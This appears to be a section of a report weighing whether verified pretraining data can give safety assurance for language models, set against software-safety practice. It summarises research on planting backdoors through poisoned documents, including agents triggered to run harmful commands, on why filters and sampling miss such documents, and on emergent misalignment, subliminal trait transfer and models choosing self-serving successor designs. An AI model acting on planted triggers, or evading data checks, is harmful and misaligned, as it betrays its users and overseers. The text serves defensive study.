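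Researchers can also look for contamination by testing the model. In 2025, Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each question in a popular test called MATH-500. The model completed more than half of the questions word for word, but none from a test released after the model. This is strong evidence that the older questions were in its training data. Failure to complete a question is much weaker evidence that the question was absent, because a model may have learned from it without memorising it.

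The safest remedy is to write new questions after the developers have finalized the corpus. This also works when the corpus is secret. But the new questions may still resemble old ones, and they become unreliable for testing later models once they appear on the web.

### What a random sample can find

When no program can decide whether a document is acceptable, people can read a random sample. The calculation is the same as for the forklift brake's test images. If a share p of the documents is bad, n random documents include at least one bad one with 95% probability when (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05, so

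n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a corpus of 10 billion documents, the results are:

| Bad documents in the corpus | Share | Random documents to read | Time at one document a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
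| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 50,000 hours |
| 250 | 1 in 40 million | 120 million | 2 million hours |

At 1,600 working hours a year, the last row would take one person 1,250 years.

Sampling works well for common defects. If auditors read 10,000 documents and find that 200 are in the wrong language, they can estimate the share in the corpus at 2%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. The margin would be the same for a corpus ten times as large. A developer could set a limit of 3% for this defect, much as the factory limited wrong labels on its photographs. A small team could check whether the corpus meets that limit in a few weeks.

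A clean sample is weak evidence that a corpus has no rare defects. If the auditors read 3,000 documents and find no hazardous ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are hazardous, but the corpus could still contain nearly 10 million hazardous documents.

Finding one bad document also does not remove the others. If the corpus contains 250, a sample of 120 million documents includes three of them on average. For a 95% chance of finding all 250, the auditors would have to read 99.98% of the corpus. All these figures assume that the auditors recognise every bad document they read. If they notice only half, they have to read twice as many documents to find the first bad one.

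Good provenance records can reduce the work by letting auditors sample a single source. Suppose all 250 documents came from one website with 10 million pages in the corpus. One in 40,000 of that site's pages would be bad, so a random sample of 120,000 of them would have a 95% chance of including at least one bad document. The auditors would need a reason to suspect that site, though, and someone hiding the documents could spread them over many sites.

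### How much rare documents matter

A defect that is too rare to find by sampling may also be too rare to matter. This is plausible for ordinary errors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text in which they had corrupted a fraction ε, and compared them with models trained on clean text. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly

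Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. The damage thus grows with the share of corrupted text. If accidental errors affect only 1 document in 40 million, they should hardly change a model's general quality.

Poisoning a corpus with deliberately planted documents can create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

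Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, investigated how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to attack. The team pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, usually on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest models. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

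The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about the same. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they continued training an existing model with a different backdoor, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

These results do not prove that 250 documents would be enough for a frontier model. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is nearly 60 times larger than the largest one in the experiment, and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor in one set of experiments, and the team did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training. But random sampling would be impractical even at the sizes they tested. If documents average 1,500 tokens, 260 billion tokens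 make about 170 million documents, and auditors would need to read about 2 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250.

### Later poisoning experiments

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a harmful command.

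The effect of the poisoning survived the clean post-training. With the more effective of two types of trigger, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With the other trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a capability test would not have revealed the poisoning.

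The experiment supports the concern about post-training, but its strongest result needed far more than 250 documents. A poisoning rate of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents in this corpus. A random sample of 3,000 would very probably include at least one poisoned document, although a reader might not notice anything wrong with it. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the less effective trigger, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore seems to depend on the behaviour, the trigger and how reliably the backdoor has to work.

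Planted text also has to get into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the probability for text that outsiders add to other people's web pages. They found that 3.4% of crawled pages were of a suitable type, that 71.9% of the additions would survive text extraction, and that 5.5% of the resulting documents would pass the filters. Multiplying these gives

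0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

This fraction is small, but Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train OLMo 3. The team simulated the additions on stored copies of pages and planted nothing on the live web.

Graf and colleagues also found some reason for optimism when they poisoned models to favour one company over a competitor and then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, however, larger models were more vulnerable. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different post-training, and neither tested a model near frontier size, so it is still unclear how the risk changes with scale.

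### What a classifier can and cannot find

A classifier can process every document, which no team of readers can. Suppose one wrongly flags only 0.1% of good documents. In a corpus of 10 billion, that comes to

0.001 × 10,000,000,000 = 10,000,000

good documents. If the classifier also catches 240 of the 250 bad ones, about 1 in 42,000 flagged documents is bad. Reading all the flagged documents at one a minute would take a person more than 100 years.

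Developers who only want to clean the corpus can delete all 10 million flagged documents without reading them. They lose 0.1% of their data, which is usually tolerable unless the false alarms fall mostly on one dialect or subject, as they did in C4. Verifying that the corpus is clean is harder, because the number of flagged documents would be practically the same whether the corpus had contained 250 bad documents or none.

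Missed documents are a greater problem than false alarms. The share of bad documents that a classifier catches is its *recall*, r. If an attacker plants N documents, N(1 − r) remain after filtering. In the main experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few. To leave at most 100, a developer would need a recall of

r ≥ 1 − 100/N

To leave no more than 100 planted documents in the corpus, a filter must remove 60% of them if there are 250, 99% if there are 10,000 and 99.99% if there are a million. The limit of 100 is only an illustration, since other backdoors may need more or fewer documents. But the calculation helps explain why Hu and colleagues say that filters need near-perfect recall.

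Recall at that level is hard to measure, because the developers would need a representative collection of bad documents, and the next attacker's documents may look different from any they have. They could instead read a sample of the documents that the classifier accepted, but they would have to read about 30 million to find out whether 1 in 10 million is bad.

Experiments with filters for poisoned data have had mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests of three anomaly detectors and a language model judge. Most configurations detected none of the poisoned examples, which resembled ordinary examples on the same subject. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a more promising method for collections of images and text. Poisoned examples have to influence a model in the same direction, so the method looks for patterns that many examples share. In tests with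 19 configurations, it suppressed a variety of attacks without being given the number of poisoned examples. However, it can remove harmless examples from a clean corpus, and attackers who know the method may find ways around it.

### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Hazardous scientific knowledge is easier to filter than planted text. Most of it appears in documents whose authors had no reason to disguise the subject, and its technical vocabulary helps a program recognise it. Missing a few documents may also matter less, depending on what they contain.

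O'Brien and colleagues used a two-step filter to find text about biology that could be relevant to weapons. A program first looked for 6,178 technical terms and accepted every document with fewer than two of them, which was over 90% of the corpus. A classifier then examined the rest. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms. Every version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

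On test documents, the list of terms had a recall of 98%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged documents that were hazardous by the team's definition, was only 44% to 58%. More than a third of the documents in the larger test set were hazardous. The share in a general web corpus is probably much lower, so precision there would be lower too.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text and gave them multiple-choice questions on the hazardous subject. When the models evaluated each answer separately, the unfiltered model got 36.3% right and the most strictly filtered one 24.4%, about the same as guessing. When they were given all four answers together, the scores were 43.0% and 35.4%. Filtering lowered the average score on general tests only from 56.1% to 55.5%. It also made the models harder to teach the missing material later.

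To find questions that a model could answer without any biological knowledge, the team gave three other language models only the four possible answers to each of the 1,273 questions. All three picked the right answer for 405 questions, which the team then left out of the test with visible answers. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information if someone included it in the prompt, and none of the models was as capable as other open models of its size.

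Anthropic's researchers reported a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would give 25%, the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

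of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers found no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities.

Their comparison of classifiers is at least as useful for verification. The team had no labelled documents, so it used language models to write harmful and harmless ones for testing. A large model given written instructions had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and a smaller, specially trained classifier scored 0.94. But when the team added the large model as a second step after the small one, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more hazardous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer who tested only on the artificial documents would have chosen the worse filter. The team also read some of the documents its classifier flagged and agreed that they were harmful,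 but reading flagged documents can reveal only false alarms, not the harmful documents that the classifier missed.

### Whether filtering still works for larger models

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) studies how the effect of filtering changes with scale, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For some models, they removed medical documents from the corpus. For others, they kept the documents but did not train the model to predict the medical tokens in them.

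Filtering became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text would have needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the performance on medical text of a model trained with individual tokens removed. When whole documents were removed instead, it would have needed about 1/30. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones. This suggests that, for some subjects, excluding harmful text does not conflict with teaching a model to refuse.

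Filtering tokens has an advantage over filtering documents because an acceptable document can still contain a few sentences that teach the model something unwanted. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, some of which contained short French passages, and that the model picked up basic French. An exclusion requirement that applies to whole documents would miss such passages unless the developers also removed a lot of harmless text around them.

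*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists what remains uncertain about filtering. It seems to work for entire scientific fields, but less well for simple tendencies such as toxicity or for narrow scientific topics. Larger models learn more from each document, so they may need more thorough filtering. They may also infer hazardous information from individually harmless facts that pass the filter. Rathi and Radford's results are encouraging on whether larger models need more thorough filtering, but their largest model was far smaller than a frontier model.

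Developers also have a reason to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that using no quality filter can be the best choice for language models. A developer who dropped quality filters would need a separate justification, and probably separate filters, for excluding hazardous text.

### Software tests are samples too

A fair objection is that functional safety does not require exhaustive testing either. If the pressure sensor sends 16-bit readings, there are 65,536 possible readings and about 10⁴⁸ possible sequences of ten. Nobody tests all of these sequences, and assessors still accept the shutdown software. Rejecting a corpus merely because nobody has read every document would therefore be unreasonable.

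Engineers can rely on a small number of software tests because they have other evidence, including the structure of the program. The shutdown function compares each reading with 8 bar, so the engineers have good reason to expect the same result for 8.1, 9 and 12 bar. They can divide the inputs into groups that the program handles the same way, then test a few values from each group and some close to the limit.

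Auditors can also divide a corpus by source, language, subject and date, and sample each part separately. This prevents a large source from dominating the sample so that problems in a small one are missed. But finding one forum thread about carburettors harmless is no evidence that the next one is, because no common program produced them. Someone who plants a document will also try to make it look like the documents around it.

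*Coverage measures* show which parts of a program its tests have run. IEC 61508 highly recommends that tests execute every statement from safety integrity level 2 upwards and every branch from level 3. At level 4, it also highly recommends that tests show each condition in a decision can change the result. If a branch has never run, engineers can write a test for it or find out why nothing reaches it.

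Checks on a corpus can be more complete than most software testing. A corpus is finite, so a program can check every document for any property that it can decide, such as a matching hash, a missing provenance record or a listed test question. For properties that require judgement, developers could count documents by subject and language, but even if every category contained documents, they would not know whether the model had enough to learn from. A subject with few documents may or may not be a gap in the corpus, unlike a program statement that no test has run, which is a definite gap in the test suite.

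Engineers also use *analysis* to examine behaviour they have not tested. They can trace how a value moves through the program, look for a division by zero, or prove that the valve command always follows a reading above 8 bar. These methods work because a programming language defines what each statement does. The closest equivalents for a corpus are searches for shared patterns, as in TraceGuard, and statistical estimates of how particular documents influence a model. Both can direct auditors to suspicious documents, but neither can prove that the rest are harmless.

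## What a verified corpus would show about the model

Suppose a developer could show that its pretraining corpus meets all its requirements. The manifest matches the stored text, each document has a provenance record, and the filters work as intended. A safety engineer would still want to know what this shows about the model.

In IEC 61508, it is worth verifying an intermediate product because that product constrains the next one. Requirement R-12 limits what a correct design for the pressure shutdown can look like, the design limits the code, and the compiler translates the code by the rules of the programming language. A reviewer who has checked the line with the 8 bar limit therefore knows something about the valve before anyone has tested it. The corresponding argument for data is:

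1. The corpus meets its requirements.
2. Training carries the properties of the corpus into the model's behaviour.
3. A verified corpus is therefore evidence about the model.

Training has no equivalent of a language definition, so the second premise is an empirical claim, and it may be true of only some properties. Most of the relevant experiments involve fine-tuning, in which researchers train an existing model further on a small dataset. A few involve pretraining, which costs much more because researchers have to train a new model for each version of the corpus.

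### Insecure code and broad misconduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained none of this. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not do this. The team called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

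How often emergent misalignment occurs depends on the questions asked. As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the original 20% rate came from eight questions that Betley's team selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 12 open models, training each one twice. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, so the effect may matter more for frontier models than for small ones. The misalignment also appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the coding skill. The same 6,000 examples could therefore produce an ordinary model or a broadly misaligned one, depending on when training stopped.

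*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect with incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and reviewers are more likely to miss them. In mixes of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Another 35 training steps on secure code almost eliminated the misalignment.

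The team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including villains. Bad advice is more probable from a villain, so training can easily reduce the loss by making the villain more prominent, which also brings out the villain's other behavior. To test this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into distinct features. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a similar structure in an open model before any fine-tuning. Blocking that structure during fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

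If the villain persona comes from pretraining, it should be possible to find the texts the model learned it from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the persona's features. They found many stories about villains and domination. But fine-tuning on these human-written documents produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and about a third of all answers in the run with that result were incoherent. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material produced up to 11% misaligned answers, with far fewer incoherent ones.

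It is unclear whether the difference comes from the question-and-answer format or the machine-written wording. An experiment in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) suggests it is the format. Models fine-tuned on human-written answers from a chemistry forum became broadly misaligned, more so with the worst-rated answers than with the best-rated ones.

Checking data is still useful despite these results, because a competent reviewer would have rejected the 6,000 insecure programs. It is harder to judge how serious a defect is. A reviewer who found the flaws would probably have expected the model to write insecure code, and might have accepted the data for a model that nobody would use for programming. All 6,000 examples would also have met a requirement to exclude violent or hateful text.

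### Traits hidden in harmless data

Even a very careful reviewer would find nothing wrong with the data in an experiment that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. It works like this:

1. The researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. They have the teacher continue sequences of random-looking numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. In the original experiments, this removed 23–38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).
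4. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never receives the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often chooses the owl.

Cloud's team called this *subliminal learning*. The effect also occurred with code and written reasoning, and it could transmit misaligned behaviour as well as a preference for owls. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model that favoured a particular animal paraphrase ordinary text. Students trained on the paraphrases chose that animal up to 19 percentage points more often, although the team had strictly filtered out unfaithful paraphrases. The effect persisted even when the text contradicted the preference.

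Cloud's team attributed this to the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. The instruction about owls changes how the teacher continues the numbers. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, its parameters can move in roughly the same direction as those of a model that prefers owls, so it acquires the preference too.

Later researchers disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with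 the system prompt used in its training and in 12.9% with no system prompt.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a suitable learning rate for each setting. With about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time. But full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference when the researchers used far more sequences. This is a problem for developers, who might expect a larger and more varied dataset to be safer.

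Transfer does not strictly require a shared starting point either, but it is usually weak between unrelated models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this in small models whose pretraining histories are public. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students preferred the target animal more strongly than any untreated student did, and the median increase in these cases was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different initial parameters and were trained on their corpus in a different order, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

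A partial explanation involves steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that researchers can strengthen to bring out a trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that traits researchers could not bring out this way, such as a love of raccoons, did not pass to the student. Tang and colleagues also found that simple statistics can carry much of the signal. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had used each number, and in one family of models this preserved 40–92% of the effect.

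An auditor could count numbers too, but would need to know how an unbiased teacher would have distributed them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) concludes that ordinary data audits would miss the signal. Hadley and Gultepe see some promise in examining gradients, because in their experiments the changes the data would make to the student correlated with the teacher's steering vector.

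*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separated the effects of the teacher from those of the data and found that the teacher determines which trait passes to the student, while the data affects how strongly it passes. For this risk, which model wrote a document matters more than what the document says. Provenance records can help where reading the documents cannot, because if a model that wrote synthetic text for the corpus later turns out to have an unwanted trait, the developer can use the records to find everything that model wrote.

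All these experiments transmitted the trait through fine-tuning. They do not measure how much of the trait a model would acquire if the synthetic text were a small part of its pretraining corpus.

### Pretraining on stories about AI

The best evidence that developers can predict a model's conduct from properties of its corpus comes from the pretraining experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models behave worse because the web is full of stories about dangerous AI. The experiment compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on an ordinary corpus and another on a corpus with most text about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents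 and well in the other's.

The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the rest. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Corpus | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
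|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples still helped after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. This supports the second premise for at least one property. A developer could turn the result into a sufficiency requirement, for example that at least 1% of the tokens show AI systems acting well under pressure.

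The bad examples are harder to interpret. After post-training, the model that had read extra stories about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suspect that early exposure to bad conduct makes such conduct easier for post-training to target. An auditor who rejected the corpus because of those stories would have rejected the one that produced the better model.

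The study also has limits. It tested models on choices between two written options, which is much simpler than working as an agent. The models were far smaller than frontier models, and the team trained only one model on each corpus. The good examples also did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

The timing of the data mattered. When the team added good examples only in an extra stage of about 1 billion tokens at the end, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added ten times as many throughout pretraining. Developers can therefore use *midtraining*, a stage between ordinary pretraining and post-training, to add documents about how a model should behave. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on the documents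 they are trained on at this stage.

But later data can override these documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained an open model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, that rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

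The charter also generalised poorly to rules that the fine-tuning examples did not demonstrate. For two such rules, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

An auditor who had verified all 190 million tokens about the charter would have badly misjudged the model's conduct. Similarly, software modules that work separately can fail together, so engineers also test the integrated system. The lesson for training data is to give priority to verifying data from the late stages of training, as Wang and colleagues also advise. This is at least feasible, because one person could read 8,192 examples in about 140 hours at one a minute.

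### Finding documents that match an output

If a model does something unexpected, its developers will want to know which documents caused it. In the pressure shutdown, an engineer can trace the valve's behaviour to a line of code, and that line to R-12. For a language model, "tracing" can mean two different methods.

The simpler method is to look for documents that share wording with the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes Ai2's tool for its OLMo models, which searches trillions of tokens in a few seconds. The tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. To find a phrase, a program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats the process on the remaining half. Searching a corpus of 15 trillion tokens this way takes about 44 steps, because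 2⁴⁴ is about 17.6 trillion. The tool finds the longest passages in the output that occur word for word in the corpus, then ranks the documents that contain them by relevance to the output.

Suppose a factory uses a model that outputs the false claim that scratches near the rim come from a worn belt. The tool might find a forum post containing that exact sentence, which would be a good lead. But the model may have learned the claim from a dozen other posts with different wording.

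Small changes can hide a source too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on seven-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. Each new name interrupts the matching text and leaves only short fragments that many programs share.

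### Estimating a document's influence

The other method is based on how the model would differ if a document had been left out of training. The *influence* of document d on an output q is the log probability of q under a model trained on the whole corpus minus its log probability under a model trained on the same corpus without d. A positive influence means that d made q more likely.

Retraining a frontier model for every document is impossible, so researchers use an approximation. They start from the trained model and calculate how its parameters would shift if d had counted slightly less in training, then how this shift would affect q. For parameters θ, the result is

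influence(d, q) ≈ ∇L_q(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_d(θ)

Here ∇L_d and ∇L_q are the gradients of the loss on the document d and on the output q. H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the total training loss curves around θ. Roughly, d has a large influence if learning d and learning q would change the same parameters in the same direction.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, H has about 4.9 × 10²¹ entries, too many to calculate in full. Computing a gradient for every document takes about as much work as training the model, or roughly $9 million in the earlier example, and storing the gradients at 2 bytes per number would take 140 gigabytes per document. Researchers therefore simplify H, compress the gradients or examine only a selection of documents. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) proposes doing most of the work at an earlier stage, so that analyzing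 each new output takes only two ordinary runs of slightly altered models.

In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google estimated how much training documents influenced the answers of a model with 8 billion parameters, using a corpus of 160 billion tokens. Their method was better than keyword search at finding documents that affected the model's answers, but worse at finding documents that stated the relevant fact. So a model does not always learn a fact from the documents a person would cite for it.

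Accuracy is the main weakness of methods that predict how training data affects a model's outputs. Researchers can measure it by retraining small models without some of the data and comparing the results with the predictions. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom reported much better predictions in 2025, but their method has to work back through the entire training run for each output.

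Even a perfect estimate of one document's influence could mislead an investigator. If nine websites carry the same forum thread, removing one copy changes almost nothing, although the nine together may have taught the model the claim. To discover this, the investigator would have to estimate the effect of removing all nine.

The following table compares both methods with the trail in the pressure shutdown:

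| | From requirement to code | Text matching | Influence estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a link | An engineer wrote this line to meet this requirement | The document and the output share wording | The output would have been less likely, or more likely, without the document |
| Origin of the link | The engineer recorded it during development | A search after the event | A calculation after the event |
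| Reliability | A reviewer can confirm it | Exact for wording, no proof of cause | An estimate, often poor for large models |
| Number of links | Usually a few | From none to millions | Potentially every document, mostly with tiny effects |

Neither method can give the reason for a behaviour the way R-12 does. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is to explain why certain examples matter, and that researchers should judge it by whether it improves pretraining decisions. This is a sensible goal for developers who want a better corpus next time, but an assessor expects much more from traceability.

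### Where the assurance should come from

One possible conclusion from this evidence is that assurance should rest mainly on tests of the finished model, with data control as support.

A verified corpus would leave too much about the model open. A few more training steps turned a normal model into a misaligned one, and 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens. In subliminal learning, data can pass every inspection and still transmit a trait. An assessor with a limited budget should therefore spend it on testing the model, which will answer the questions and run the commands. Data records would still help explain a failed test and correct the next version.

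Someone who trusts the data more can reply that tests miss problems their questions don't elicit. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

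The same pattern appeared after training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to the usual questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when the system prompt included an instruction to answer in the form of Python code. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not fully remove the effect. A tester could learn from the training data to ask about fish or code, but with only the model would need a lucky guess.

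Testers are unlikely to find a deliberate backdoor by chance. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 4,000 years.

The other conclusion is that some properties are better secured in the data. The clearest candidates involve the absence of something, such as hazardous knowledge or deliberate tampering. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, a tester cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has it and still refuses. The unlearning experiments showed that hidden knowledge can easily resurface, whereas models trained on filtered text were much harder to teach the missing material. Controlled access and hashes can show that nobody changed the approved files, which no test of the model can do.

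Nobody knows whether such a filter has worked until someone tests a model trained on the filtered data. Chen and colleagues, for example, had to train and test a model to discover that their two-step filter had not reduced hazardous knowledge. Hashes have a similar limit, since they detect changes made after approval but not poisoned pages that were already in the crawl.

This reply is right about how developers learn that a filter works, but they do not have to learn it from the frontier model alone. They can train small models with and without the filter, measure the difference, and then use the same version of the filter on the full corpus. Engineers qualify a compiler in a similar way before they use it on safety-related code. The weak point is that the results may not hold for large models, which may infer more from the remaining text.

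Whether the corpus or the finished model provides better evidence therefore depends on the claim. For a claim about conduct, such as that a model refuses dangerous requests or follows its instructions, most of the evidence must come from the finished model, because the same pretraining corpus can lead to very different conduct. A verified corpus gives an assessor no good reason to accept fewer tests of conduct. For a claim that a model lacks certain knowledge, the filtering records and the small-model experiments should carry more weight than a list of refusals. The developer should still try to elicit the knowledge, including by fine-tuning a copy of the model on related material.
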